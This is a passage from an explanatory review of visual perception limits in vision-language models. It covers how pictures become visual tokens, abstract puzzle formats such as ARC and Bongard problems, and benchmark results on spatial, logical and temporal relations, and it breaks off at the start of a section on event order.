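# Visual perception limits in vision-language models: logical, spatial and temporal relations in abstract pictures

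## How a model reads a picture, and what abstract picture tests ask

A vision-language model, which many papers call a "multimodal large language model", is a language model that also takes pictures as input. The current Claude, GPT and Gemini models are examples, as are open models such as Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, which anyone can download and inspect. They caption photographs, read receipts and explain charts, but many of them do far worse on abstract pictures made of shapes, grids or symbols, where the answer depends on structure and not on knowledge of the world. For example, a model can name the red circle and the blue square in a drawing but get wrong which one is inside the other.

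Psychologists and AI researchers have long used abstract pictures to test reasoning, assuming that anyone can see what is in them. That assumption may fail for a vision-language model. A low score could mean that the model did not find the rule or that it misperceived the picture, and these problems call for different remedies. The cause also depends on the model. Much of the detailed evidence comes from small open models or from systems at least a year old, and the frontier models of late 2026 are much stronger.

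### From patches to words

Most vision-language models consist of a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. In Gemma 3, an open model from Google, the encoder divides a picture of 896 by 896 pixels into 64 rows of 64 square patches, each 14 pixels wide. It turns each of the 4,096 patches into a vector, a list of numbers that describes the patch and, to some extent, its surroundings. The connector averages neighbouring vectors to produce a grid of 16 by 16, then converts these 256 vectors to the length that the language model uses. These figures come from *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). The language model receives the converted vectors, called "visual tokens", instead of the pixels. It processes them in one sequence with the words of the question and produces its answer piece by piece as text.

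Connectors differ a lot in how much they reduce the number of vectors passed to the language model. *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compares three open models that all start from 576 patch vectors. LLaVA passes on all 576, Qwen2.5-VL merges each block of four into one and passes on 144, and Idefics2 passes on 64. Qwen3-VL, a newer model from Alibaba's Qwen team, also merges blocks of four. According to its technical report (Qwen, 2025), it also sends vectors from three depths of the encoder through separate connectors into the first three layers of the language model.

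Developers seldom train the encoder from scratch. They usually start with one already trained to match pictures with captions, such as the SigLIP encoders in Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL. Some recent designs drop the encoder and feed the patches to the language model with almost no processing. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, found that the early layers of the language model then do the encoder's work, but at every size they trained, these models needed more compute to reach the same result on pictures.

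### Where place and grouping can get lost

Information can go missing at each of these steps, beginning with the cutting. The edge of a grid cell may run through the middle of a patch. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grid2Matrix*, measured what this costs. They drew coloured grids, froze the encoders of two open models, and trained a small extra network, a probe, to read the colour of every cell from the encoder's vectors. The probe recovered cells that lay wholly inside one patch more often than cells that a border split. This mattered only on very dense grids, however. With 32 by 32 cells the probe got every cell right for both models. Yet one of those models, Qwen3-VL-8B, got just 35% of the cells right on a 12-by-12 grid when it had to type out the grid itself, and blind guessing among the three colours would give 33%. The encoder had the colours and the complete model failed to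 deliver them. (The comparison flatters the encoder somewhat, since the probe had training on exactly this task.)

A language model takes its input as a sequence, so the patches are flattened into one, row by row. In *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026), the patch in row r and column c of a grid W patches wide gets the number rW + c. With 64 patches to a row, a patch is one step from its right-hand neighbour and 64 steps from the patch just below. The model needs an extra signal, a position encoding, to recover that both are equally close. Alam, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models*, argue that the usual training recipe discards the two-dimensional structure at this point. "Discards" looks too strong given the results in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, where Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) study binding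 (keeping track of which property belongs to which object). They could read the order of three objects almost perfectly from the visual tokens of Qwen2-VL-7B, and even tokens from the empty background carried information about that order.

The connector changes the vectors a lot, but that doesn't necessarily mean information is lost. Li and colleagues compared each picture's nearest neighbours before and after the connector. In Qwen2.5-VL, about nine in ten neighbours changed, yet the top result in a search for matching bird photographs was correct more often after the connector (10.7%) than before (4.2%). In LLaVA, fewer neighbours changed, but accuracy on the same search fell from 8.3% to 6.2%. Bird photographs are very different from grids, so these results don't establish how a connector affects information about a cell's position.

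The language model may also receive information about position but make little use of it. In *Beyond Semantics*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly shuffled the visual tokens of LLaVA-1.5 7B, a model from 2023, before they reached the language model. Accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, fell only from 61.4% to 58.6%, and on three other tests it fell by less than a point. This does not prove that the model makes little use of position, because the questions may not require spatial detail, as Qi and colleagues note. A shuffled token could also still carry the position that the encoder had already written into it, as Cui and colleagues found in a later model.

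Solving a puzzle also requires grouping, which means seeing which marks belong together. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) compared 45 models with people on four grouping tasks, such as picking the odd one out among three coloured marks. Vision encoders on their own captured much of this grouping, yet none of the seven small open models (8 billion parameters at most) beat guessing on objects, and only three did on colours. Small models therefore often lose grouping information between the encoder and the answer, but ten of the 23 closed models beat the best encoder on objects, so the design does not make this loss inevitable.

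Models also read marks more accurately when they look like writing. In *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?*, Levental (2026) gave three frontier models of February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Thinking) the same fifteen 15-by-15 grids in two forms: as pictures of the characters "#" and ".", and as black and white squares. The score, which penalises both missed and invented black cells, was 63 to 84% for the characters and 29 to 39% for the squares. The exact figures are unreliable with so few grids, but a gap this wide in three companies' models is unlikely to be due to chance. Training is a likely cause. Qwen, for example, collected 30 million samples for reading text in images for Qwen3-VL alone.

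### Logical, spatial and temporal relations

A *logical relation* is sameness, difference, a comparison of numbers, membership in a set, or some combination of these, such as "filled in exactly one of the two". For example, in a picture of two triangles and a square, two of the shapes match and one does not. This relation stays the same however the three shapes are arranged.

A *spatial relation* concerns position, containment, contact, symmetry, rotation or order in space. For example, a picture of a dot inside a ring and a picture of a dot beside a ring contain the same two items, so a list of the items would not tell them apart.

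A *temporal relation* concerns before and after, change and motion. If three frames show a ball first at the left, then in the middle, then at the right, the ball moves right. In reverse order, the same frames show it moving left.

Still puzzles often show time as the order of panels, such as a "before" grid next to an "after" grid or a row of figures that changes step by step. This turns a temporal relation into a spatial one, because the model has to locate the panels correctly before it can tell which came first. Video input can give the order in text instead. Qwen3-VL, for instance, gets a timestamp such as "3.0 seconds" before each group of frames. A model could do well with one format and badly with the other.

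### The puzzle formats

The Russian computer scientist M. M. Bongard devised a hundred problems in the 1960s to show how far machines lagged behind human vision. Each **Bongard problem** has six drawings that obey a rule and six that break it, and the solver must state the rule in words. *Bongard-LOGO* (Nie, Yu and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into 12,000 computer-generated problems. Short programs in the drawing language LOGO produce the figures from lines and arcs. One problem might contrast six convex shapes with six concave ones, while the rule in another might be an exact sequence of strokes that has no name. In a **Bongard-LOGO** problem, the solver only has to decide whether a new figure fits the rule, so random guessing is right half the time. The rule never depends on a shape's size, orientation or position, so the problems test the perception of form and hardly test the perception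 of location.

**Raven's Progressive Matrices**, a test designed for people and published in 1938, typically shows a three-by-three array of figures with the last one missing. The figures follow rules along the rows or columns, such as gaining one dot at each step, making a quarter turn, or combining the first two figures in a row to form the third. The solver picks the missing figure from a set of options, often eight.

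François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (**ARC**) in 2019. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), each task gives three to five pairs of coloured grids, each an input and its output, followed by a new input. The solver has two attempts to produce the exact matching output, with no partial credit. Grids have at most 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. If a full-size grid filled Gemma 3's input image, each visual token would cover about three and a half cells. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, keeps the format but makes the rules harder, while ARC-AGI-3 replaces the pairs with small interactive games.

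**Mini-ARC** has smaller grids, fewer colours and simpler changes. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of these grid tasks. A two-by-two block in the bottom corner contains one yellow cell, whose position determines how far a green object elsewhere in the grid must turn. The solver needs to find the yellow cell, compare the green object before and after, and connect the cell's position to the object's turn.

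**ACRE** tests causal reasoning. Objects stand on a platform that lights up whenever at least one of them is a "Blicket", a made-up word from experiments with toddlers. Six pictures show the results for various combinations, and the solver must then decide whether the light will be on, off or undetermined for a new combination. Counting how often an object appears with the light is not enough. Suppose the platform lights up for a cube and a cylinder together, and also for the cube alone. The cylinder has only ever stood on a lit platform, but the cube alone could account for the light, so the right answer for the cylinder alone is "undetermined". This is backward blocking, one of four question types that *Towards A Unified Neural Architecture for Visual Recognition and Reasoning* (2023) lists. The original paper, *ACRE* (2021), deliberately uses plain rendered solids to keep perception easy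 and leave the difficulty in the reasoning.

**Relational match-to-sample** comes from research on children and apes. In the version used in *Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026), two sample pictures share a nonsense label. One might show three circles in the sizes small, large, small, and the other three triangles in the same pattern. The solver then chooses which of two new pictures should get the label. One shows squares in the order small, large, small, and the other reuses the circles and triangles but breaks the pattern. Neither choice is wrong in itself, because the test measures whether a solver matches by relation or by object. A model that picks the familiar objects may have read every size correctly.

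### Perception, reasoning and the bottleneck claim

*Perception* means identifying the items in a picture, along with their properties and positions. *Reasoning* means inferring a rule from what one has perceived (induction) and applying it to a new case (deduction). Wang and colleagues divide solving a puzzle into four steps: perceive the demonstrations, infer the rule, perceive the test picture, and apply the rule. An early mistake tends to ruin the later steps, so one cannot tell from the final answer alone which step failed first.

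The *perception bottleneck* claim is that errors in perception lower a model's score more than errors in reasoning do. Wang and colleagues make this claim about ARC and similar tests. It is surprising because these tests were meant to have easy pictures. Vahdati and colleagues explain ARC's small grids and few colours as a way to keep perceptual difficulty low. Part of the argument for the claim is that people find an ARC task much harder when it is printed as rows of digits instead of coloured cells, although the rule is the same. Human scores on the coloured version may therefore depend heavily on eyesight.

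In a matrix puzzle from *VisuRiddles* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), misreading a single cell is enough to produce a wrong answer. Each figure in the last row is a hexagon with 12 triangular cells. A cell in the right-hand figure is filled if it is filled in both the left and middle figures or empty in both. The left figure has cells 2, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 11 filled, and the middle one has 1, 3, 4, 6, 11 and 12. Cells 6 and 11 are filled in both, and cells 9 and 10 are empty in both, so the right-hand figure has cells 6, 9, 10 and 11 filled.

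If a model misreads cell 9 of the left figure as filled, the two figures no longer match there, and the answer becomes 6, 10 and 11. Any other single misreading also flips exactly one cell of the answer, because the rule works cell by cell.

Suppose a model reads each cell correctly with probability 0.98, independently of the rest. The chance that it reads all 24 cells correctly is 0.98²⁴, or about 62%. At 0.95 per cell, the chance is 29%. These figures assume the model already knows the rule. To find the rule, it must also read the rows above. The first row adds three squares of eight cells each, which doubles the total to 48 cells and lowers the chances to 38% and 9%. The same model would score very well if tested on the colour of one cell at a time.

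Real puzzles are easier than this arithmetic implies. This one offers four options, so a model with one cell wrong can still choose the nearest option and score the point. Errors also tend to cluster in the same pictures. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash got 99.2% of cells right on 12-by-12 grids. If errors at that rate were independent, about 31% of the grids would have no mistakes, but the model got 69.7% of them entirely right. Accuracy per cell is therefore a poor guide to puzzle scores, and it is better to count the pictures a model reads entirely correctly.

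### Where perception ends

The hexagon puzzle is unusual in that its items are unambiguous. It has twelve cells, each filled or empty. An ARC grid also consists of cells, but its rules usually concern objects. Whether six adjacent blue cells are one object, two touching objects, or part of the background can depend on the rule the solver is trying to find, so identifying the objects may already be part of solving the puzzle.

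Papers disagree on how often this happens. Wang and colleagues define perception as recognising meaningful objects, and hold that people recognise the objects in these tests immediately and unambiguously. Vahdati and colleagues say ARC is difficult partly because objects can be implicit and a grid can be divided in several plausible ways. Each description probably fits some tasks but not others.

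Nie and colleagues give the clearest example of why perception and induction are hard to separate cleanly. The same figure of crossing lines appears in two of their problems. In one, the rule is "four straight lines", and a line counts as one even where another crosses it. In the other, the rule is "six straight lines", and each crossing cuts a line into pieces. Nobody could count the lines from the figure alone. The solver must compare it with the other drawings to find what they share, which one would ordinarily call induction.

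Test designers can move the border by how they draw the pictures. Minegishi and colleagues give all the objects in a sample the same shape so that a solver can tell which ones belong together. They note that with mixed shapes, the solver would also have to work out the grouping. Yan and colleagues describe errors in "perceptual strategy", where a model cannot settle whether to look at a figure's symmetry axis or its right angles. It is not obvious which side of the border these errors fall on.

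Where researchers draw the line between perception and reasoning affects how they measure the bottleneck. If they replace a grid with the words "a green L-shape and a red square", the model receives the grouping of the cells as well as their colours and places. A bare list of cell colours leaves out the grouping, so the model has to find the shapes in a string of digits. If the score rises with the wordier description, the whole gain counts as perception under Wang and colleagues' definition. Under a stricter definition that limits perception to the cells, the description already includes some of the reasoning.

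## Tests of spatial and logical relations in still pictures

Matrix puzzles and ARC tasks test both perception and the ability to find a rule. To test perception with as little reasoning as possible, researchers ask about a single relation in a single picture, such as whether a mug is left of a plate, whether two shapes match, or which bin a winding line leads to. People find most of these questions easy. A model that gets them wrong is unlikely to solve a puzzle that depends on several such relations.

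### Building a clean test

A model can often answer a question about a spatial relation without detecting the relation. Mugs usually stand on tables, so a model that recognises a mug and a table can answer "on" and nearly always be right. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, ruled out this shortcut by photographing the same objects in four arrangements. Their What'sUp test consists of 205 such sets of four photographs. One set shows a mug on, under, to the left of and to the right of a table, with nearly the same camera position and lighting. The model receives one photograph at a time and picks from four captions that differ only in the preposition.

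Sets like these also allow stricter scoring. A model that always answers "on" gets 25% of the photographs right, the same as random guessing. If a point requires correct answers for all four photographs in a set, that model scores zero, and random guessing earns a point on about one set in 256. Kamath and colleagues scored 18 models by sets and by pairs of opposites, such as "on" and "under". All 18 did very poorly on both measures, although the best got nearly half of the individual photographs right.

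If a model can't recognise a blender, a wrong answer about whether the blender is to the left of a cupcake doesn't show that it misunderstands "left", so object recognition needs to be tested separately. Khemlani, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition*, therefore began with pictures of 64 single objects. The three models they went on to test each named at least 96% of the objects.

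A human baseline shows whether the questions have clear answers, but it depends on who took the test. *KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares models with only three children, aged six and seven. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 adults on all 388 questions and 80 children from one school on a short version with 20 questions. It reports that the best model trailed six-year-olds by about 20 points on the short version, a difference of about four questions.

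In photographs, unlike in most abstract pictures, "left" and "right" can depend on whether they are judged from the viewer's side or the object's. A plant can be to the left of a bench as the viewer sees it but on the bench's own right. Liu, Emerson and Collier (2022), in *Visual Spatial Reasoning*, counted a caption as true if it held from either side. Of 616 true captions about left and right, 84% held only from the viewer's side, 11% only from the object's, and 5% from both. Plain shapes such as circles avoid this ambiguity because they have no front. This difference alone could make a model do worse on photographs than on abstract pictures.

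### Early results, 2022 to 2024

Liu and colleagues collected nearly 11,000 pairs of a photograph and a caption, covering 66 relations from "under" to "facing away from". To keep annotators from choosing trivial relations such as "near", the researchers showed them two photographs with the same kinds of object and asked for a relation that held in only one. Models had to judge each caption true or false, so guessing gives 50%. People got 95.4% right. The best model, LXMERT, got 70.1%, even after training on examples of the task. The models did little better than guessing on captions about orientation, such as "facing" or "parallel to".

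On What'sUp, the best model, BLIP-VQA, got 47.8% of the photographs right, compared with 25% for guessing and 100% for people. BLIP-VQA's better-known score of 56% is an average over What'sUp and two other sets of photographs, which offer only two captions per photograph. Guessing gives 41.7% on that average, and the highest-scoring model, XVLM-COCO, reached 60.4%. BLIP-VQA nearly matched people on VQAv2, a popular collection of questions about photographs, so a high score there evidently didn't require a firm grasp of "left" and "under".

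Kamath and colleagues also ran a control that suggests the test's format doesn't explain the result. They recoloured 25 of the objects red, yellow, green or blue and offered four captions that differed only in the colour. Four versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, chose the right colour every time but averaged 31% on prepositions. The models could therefore tell captions apart by a single word when that word described an object rather than a relation.

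Most of these 18 models only score how well a caption fits a picture, and they resemble the vision encoders of current systems more than the complete systems. In *Do Vision-Language Models Really Understand Visual Language?*, Hou, Giledereli and colleagues (2024) tested complete systems, including GPT-4o. They generated diagrams with two to nine labelled items and arrows between some of them, then asked three kinds of multiple-choice question. Some were about the items alone, such as which of four words appears in the diagram. Others were about implicit relations, which the diagram shows only through position, such as which label is to the left of "cow". The rest were about explicit relations, which the diagram shows as arrows, such as which two items an arrow connects.

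GPT-4o recognised the items in 99.2% of cases, but got only 77.3% of the questions about position right and 76.6% of those about arrows. It counted all the labels in a diagram perfectly, but its accuracy fell to 55.3% when it had to count only those to the left of a given item. Since the model could count the labels, it must have had trouble deciding which ones to include.

Accuracy also falls as the number of relations increases, and a row of a matrix puzzle usually contains more than three. Hou and colleagues sorted about a thousand real diagrams, such as food webs and water cycles, by the number of items in them. Answers about items stayed about equally accurate in crowded diagrams, while answers about relations got worse. For photographs, *Referring Expressions as a Lens into Spatial Language Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that models found a described object less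 reliably when the description contained two or three spatial relations than when it contained one or none.

### Are captions to blame?

Kamath and colleagues looked for the cause in LAION-2B, a huge web collection of captioned pictures that developers have used to train CLIP models. Only 0.2% of the captions contain a common spatial preposition in its spatial sense. Many of those are ambiguous, because web authors follow no convention about whose left they mean. Others state what anyone could guess without the picture, such as a house being above the water.

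The training method makes the problem worse. CLIP learns by picking the right caption for a picture from a batch of thousands. To tell a Bernese mountain dog from the other dogs in the batch, it has to learn what the breed looks like. But a batch will almost never contain two captions that differ only in a preposition, such as "dog under a table" and "dog on a table", so the model can find the right caption without using the preposition.

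One small experiment supports this account. Kamath and colleagues took photographs of one object behind another and asked two CLIP models which object was "behind". The models scored 52%, where guessing gives 50%. With the wording "in the background", they scored 67%. They had apparently learned something about depth but had mostly linked it to the word "background", which appears in 0.84% of the captions, more often than all the prepositions in the study combined.

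Training on more captions with prepositions did not solve the problem, however. Kamath and colleagues trained a CLIP model further on four million such captions, and its What'sUp score rose only from 31.0% to 33.1%. They then added a false copy of each caption with the preposition reversed, so that the model would need the preposition to identify the true caption. The model failed to fit even its training data. It could narrow the choice to the true caption and its false copy but couldn't learn to tell which was true. Liu and colleagues likewise found almost no connection between a model's accuracy on a relation and the number of training examples for that relation in their own data.

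So the caption explanation probably accounts for why encoders of this kind start out weak on relations, but doesn't fully explain why they stay weak. XVLM, which did best on the combined tests, had learned from captions tied to marked regions of the picture, which suggests that a model benefits from being shown where things are. It is unclear how far any of this applies to newer models, because their developers train them on much more than web captions, and Cui and colleagues found that the visual tokens of one of them preserved the order of objects.

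### The same question in other words

Anyone who sees that a blender is to the left of a cupcake can answer any question that depends on that fact. Khemlani and colleagues tested whether vision-language models can do the same. Each picture in their TableTest shows two objects side by side on a bare table, and the set covers all 4,032 ordered pairs of 64 objects. They asked three open models, with 7 to 11 billion parameters, eight forms of question about the pictures. As a control, they replaced each picture with two sentences, such as "The blender is on the left side of the table," and asked the same questions. The accompanying table gives the accuracy of one model, Llama 3.2, on six of the eight forms.

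| Form of the question | With the picture | With the sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Is A to the left of or to the right of B? | 98% | 98% |
| True or false: A is to the left of B | 86% | 99% |
| Choose a true statement from four | 86% | 93% |
| Choose a false statement from four | 44% | 85% |
| Complete: A is to the ___ of B | 74% | 93% |
| Complete: ___ is to the left of ___ | 26% | 96% |

Two of the four statements are always false, so 44% on the fourth form is worse than guessing. The 26% on the last form is even stranger, because Llama could name the objects, complete the sentence when given the facts in words, and tell left from right in the same pictures when the question named both objects. It could not reliably combine these abilities.

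This matters for the perception bottleneck because a researcher who used only the last form would have concluded that Llama 3.2 can't see left and right, while one who used only the first would have concluded that it sees them almost perfectly. The information was clearly available to the model, so "perception error" is at best a loose name for the failure. The three models are old and small, and a frontier model would very likely do better on all eight forms. But the finding is a reason for caution about any benchmark that uses a single wording, as most do.

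An average score can also hide a bias toward one answer. When InstructBLIP, the weakest of the three models, had to fill in "left" or "right", it answered "left" almost regardless of the picture. It was correct 92% of the time when the answer was "left" and 12% of the time when it was "right", for an overall score of 52%, about what guessing would give.

### Right answers without the relation

Hou and colleagues found that GPT-4o did poorly on simple generated diagrams but recognised 84.1% of the relations in real scientific diagrams when the question drew on general knowledge. They suspected that it was answering from prior knowledge, so they deleted all the arrows from a diagram of a food web. GPT-4o still named the correct predator. When they replaced the arrows with random ones, which changed the right answer, GPT-4o's answer stayed the same.

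A larger experiment supports the result from that one diagram. Hou and colleagues generated new diagrams in which arrows connected only words with related meanings. Across nine models, average accuracy at recognising connections rose from 58.9% to 70.9%, while accuracy at counting them hardly changed, from 52.6% to 53.3%. This is presumably because models can use general knowledge to guess that two things are connected, but not how many arrows someone has drawn. They can't use such knowledge to guess connections in abstract pictures, which is one reason why a model that explains a textbook diagram fluently may fail on a row of hexagons.

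Models can also exploit a skewed answer key. In *SpatialChain*, Sousa, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) selected 899 questions about photographs, most of which require several spatial relations. All but four have a yes-or-no answer, and the answer to 566 is "yes", so a model that always answered "yes" would score 63%. Compared with that baseline, GPT-5.4's score of 72.2% is unimpressive and Claude Sonnet 4.6's 79.9% is moderate. GPT-5.4 got 80% of the "yes" questions right but only 59% of the "no" questions.

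Weighting "yes" and "no" questions equally also changes how the models compare. On plain accuracy, a version of Qwen3-VL-8B that Sousa and colleagues trained on similar questions leads GLM-4.1-9B, a small open model without such training, by 85.0% to 81.3%. With equal weighting, the lead shrinks to about half a point. Khemlani and colleagues found the same bias towards agreeing in older models, which judged 88% of true statements correctly but only 66% of false ones.

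Sousa and colleagues also tested whether models reached correct answers by using the correct relations. Each photograph comes with a scene graph, which lists the objects in it and the relations between them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as a judge, comparing each model's written reasoning with this list. Four of the nine models reached at least 79% accuracy but had "shortcut rates" above 39%, meaning they often gave a correct answer with reasoning that the judge marked as unfaithful to the scene. The judge agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. However, the measure depends on what a model writes down, and a short explanation may leave out a relation that the model did use. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 wrote only a quarter to a third as much as the reference solutions.

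SpatialChain can show which relations cause the most errors only among the common ones. "Left of" and "right of" account for 62.7% of its training questions, and its test questions are similarly skewed. Some relations have fewer than 20 test questions, and Sousa and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from them. With 20 questions and a true accuracy of 80%, chance alone can easily move the score by 17 points in either direction.

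### Harder relations and newer models

Several tests from 2026 go beyond left and right. BabyVision's 22 types of question are modelled on children's textbooks and developmental tests, and include mazes, paper folding, shadows and mirrored patterns. About two thirds require a free answer, so guessing helps little. KidVis has ten tasks of 50 questions each, such as reading clocks, finding a figure hidden among lines and fitting jigsaw pieces. *PURESPACE* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses computer-drawn solids made of irregular flat layers. The model must choose the picture that shows the solid turned by 45 degrees, the solid from above, or the piece that would complete it into a cube. *SPATIALAB* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) uses cluttered real scenes with 21 objects on average. Each question appears once with four options and once without.

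| Test | Questions | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyVision, Chen and colleagues | 388 | 94.1% | 49.7% (Gemini 3 Pro Preview) |
| KidVis, Wang and colleagues | 500 | 95.3% | 67.3% (GPT-5) |
| PURESPACE, unrelated options, Li and colleagues | 3,600 | 97.1% | 38.6% (GPT-5) |
| PURESPACE, similar options, Li and colleagues | 3,600 | 94.2% | 44.5% (GPT-4o) |
| SpatiaLab, four options, Wasi and colleagues | 1,400 | 87.6% | 54.9% (InternVL3.5-72B) |
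| SpatiaLab, free answers, Wasi and colleagues | 1,400 | 64.9% | 40.9% (GPT-5-mini) |

All the models in this table date from January 2026 or earlier, so the gaps can't be assumed to hold for the frontier models of late 2026. The gaps are useful mainly for comparing one kind of relation with another.

**Following a line** was among the models' weakest skills. In BabyVision, Gemini 3 Pro Preview got 13.2% on questions about which points a tangle of lines connects, and 30.0% on mazes. Adults got 89.5% and 95.0%. On KidVis, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored lowest in visual tracking, at 48.0% and 50.7%, although that category also includes the hidden figures and a search for numbers in order. The weakness matters in abstract puzzles wherever lines cross, as in many Bongard problems.

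**Sameness** gave uneven results. On the BabyVision questions that ask for two identical items among many similar ones, the best model got 26.5% and people got 80%. Finding the one different item went better, with 56.3% for the best model and 87.5% for people. On "logic patterns", where the figures follow a rule, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2 both reached 67.9%. If reasoning were the main obstacle, one would expect the opposite order, with plain matching easier than finding a rule. The comparison is rough, because a type has only about 18 questions on average and the types differ in how much detail they contain. (Relational match-to-sample, with its few large shapes, tests sameness with far less clutter.)

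**Solid shapes** were hard for models in both tests that used them. Adults counted the blocks in BabyVision's drawings of stacks without error, while the best model scored 20.5%. Some blocks in each stack are hidden, so the solver has to infer them from the ones above. PURESPACE's viewpoints avoid most hidden parts, but no model reached 50% overall on that test.

In the easy version of PURESPACE, the wrong options show unrelated solids. In the hard version, they show the original solid with one corner moved. People did slightly worse on the hard version, but GPT-4o did better, scoring 44.5% against 36.3% on the easy one. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have no coherent grasp of space. A flaw in the options could also explain it. Each wrong option differs from the correct one by a single corner, but two wrong options usually differ from each other by two corners. The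 correct option is therefore the most typical of the four, and a model could pick it without understanding the question picture. Consistent with this, GPT-4o gained on the views from above and the missing pieces, where all the options share one viewpoint, and lost a little on rotation, where the viewpoints can differ. Running the test without the question picture would show whether the flaw explains the gain.

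Other models scored below chance on the hard version. Qwen3-VL-8B got 15% on the missing pieces, ten points below chance. A gap that large over 1,200 questions can't be bad luck, so something in the pictures must have led it to choose wrong options.

SpatiaLab shows how much the answer format matters. InternVL3.5-72B and GPT-5-mini scored almost the same when given four options, at 54.9% and 54.3%. Without options, InternVL3.5-72B fell to 23.4% and GPT-5-mini only to 40.9%. People's scores also dropped by 23 points, which suggests that many of the questions have more than one defensible answer, or that the marking was strict. A model's low score with free answers is therefore partly due to the questions. The cluttered scenes are also very different from abstract pictures, so the result is best treated as background.

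### What has improved

By 2024, GPT-4o made few errors in recognising and counting the items in a simple diagram, or in telling left from right in an uncluttered scene if the question had a convenient form. Progress has been fast on some harder tests and absent on others. On KidVis, GPT-4o scored 40.1 and its successor GPT-5 scored 67.3, improving on all six of the skills that Wang and colleagues distinguish. On PURESPACE, GPT-5 scored barely higher than GPT-4o in the easy version and ten points lower in the hard one.

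A gap can also close for one company's model while remaining wide for others. One type of BabyVision question involves following lines that cross each other. Gemini 3 Pro Preview got 83.3% of these right and GPT-5.2 got 55.6%, while Claude 4.5 Opus, Grok 4 and Qwen3-VL-Plus got none, although they could discuss the picture at length. The difficulty therefore did not lie in the general design of vision-language models, since at least one of them had largely overcome it.

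Increasing model size seems to help only modestly. Within the Qwen3-VL family, BabyVision scores were 14.6% with 4 billion parameters, 13.1% with 8 billion, 17.4% with 32 billion and 22.2% with 235 billion. On KidVis, the 30-billion version did slightly worse than the 8-billion one. Longer reasoning also brought a small gain, though it is of limited use if the model has misread the picture. At the largest size, the version that writes out its reasoning before answering scored 22.2% on BabyVision, against 19.5% for the version that doesn't. Wasi and colleagues found that prompting models to reason step by step often lowered their scores on SpatiaLab.

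### What a wrong answer leaves open

In one BabyVision picture, tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. Gemini 3 Pro Preview matched the newspaper correctly but swapped the bins of the other two. Chen and colleagues conclude that it switched lines where they cross. That is plausible, but a model that followed both lines correctly and then mixed up their starting objects would give the same answer. The model's written account describes a route, but such accounts don't always match what a model has computed.

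Researchers who agree on the failure also disagree about its cause. Wang and colleagues suspect that cutting the picture into patches causes it by breaking up continuous lines. Chen and colleagues attribute it to language. They argue that a person follows the line by eye, while the model has to turn it into statements such as "curves down, then left", which lose the exact shape. If they are right, models that can draw their answer should do better. Chen and colleagues tested this with three image generators, which had to mark the solution on the picture. The best scored 18.3% overall, and all three scored zero on mazes and on connecting lines. This counts only somewhat against the language explanation, because the generators are different models and may fail to draw a path that they have found.

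*AxisBench* (Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues, 2025) divides one skill, working out how a scene looks from another viewpoint, into parts: recognising the objects from the new side, placing them relative to one another, and imagining the movement. Asking about each part separately can help show why a model fails the complete task, since it may fail only one of them.

Li and colleagues instead gave some of the model's steps to other programs. They trained a separate network to read the exact shape of a PURESPACE solid from its picture. A language model identified the view that the question called for, and ordinary graphics software drew the solid in that view. The vision-language model then only had to find the option that matched the drawing. GPT-4o's score rose from 36.3% to 97.4% on the easy questions and from 44.5% to 87.6% on the hard ones. InternVL3.5-4B, a small open model, rose from 29.4%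 to 95.2% on the easy questions.

Li and colleagues conclude from this that perception, rather than reasoning, limits the model. The experiment doesn't support so definite a claim, because their system both reads the shape and rotates it for the model, and many would count mental rotation as reasoning. Separating perception from reasoning would require giving the model the exact shape and having it do the rotation. GPT-4o still got a fifth of the hard rotation questions wrong when given the finished drawing, and it is unclear whether the separate network had misread the solid or GPT-4o had overlooked the one corner that was out of place.

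## Tests of order, change and motion

To understand a short film of a ball rolling into a tower of blocks and the tower falling down, a viewer has to recognise both events and put them in order. Seeing motion is a third ability. A moth on tree bark can be invisible until it moves, because its outline can be detected only by comparing one moment with the next. Vision-language models can have one of these abilities without the others, so a single score for "video understanding" can hide which ones a model lacks.

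### How a video becomes still pictures

A camera usually records 24 to 30 frames per second, and most models treat each frame as a separate picture. Gemma 3 uses 256 visual tokens for one picture, so ten seconds of video would take 76,800 tokens at 30 frames per second and 2,560 at one frame per second. Software therefore often picks frames at regular intervals and discards the rest. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave at most 500 evenly spaced frames to models that can't take a video file directly. For a ten-minute video, that would be one frame every 1.2 seconds.

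An event shorter than the gap between frames can be missing from every frame. Direction can also become ambiguous. For example, a clock hand that makes three quarters of a turn clockwise between two frames ends up where a quarter turn anticlockwise would have put it.

Even a model that receives every frame has to compare them to detect motion, because no single frame contains it. According to *Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), current designs typically extract the contents of each frame first and connect the frames afterwards. If the encoder drops a detail because it looks like meaningless texture, later steps can't use it to detect movement.

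### Recognising events but not their order

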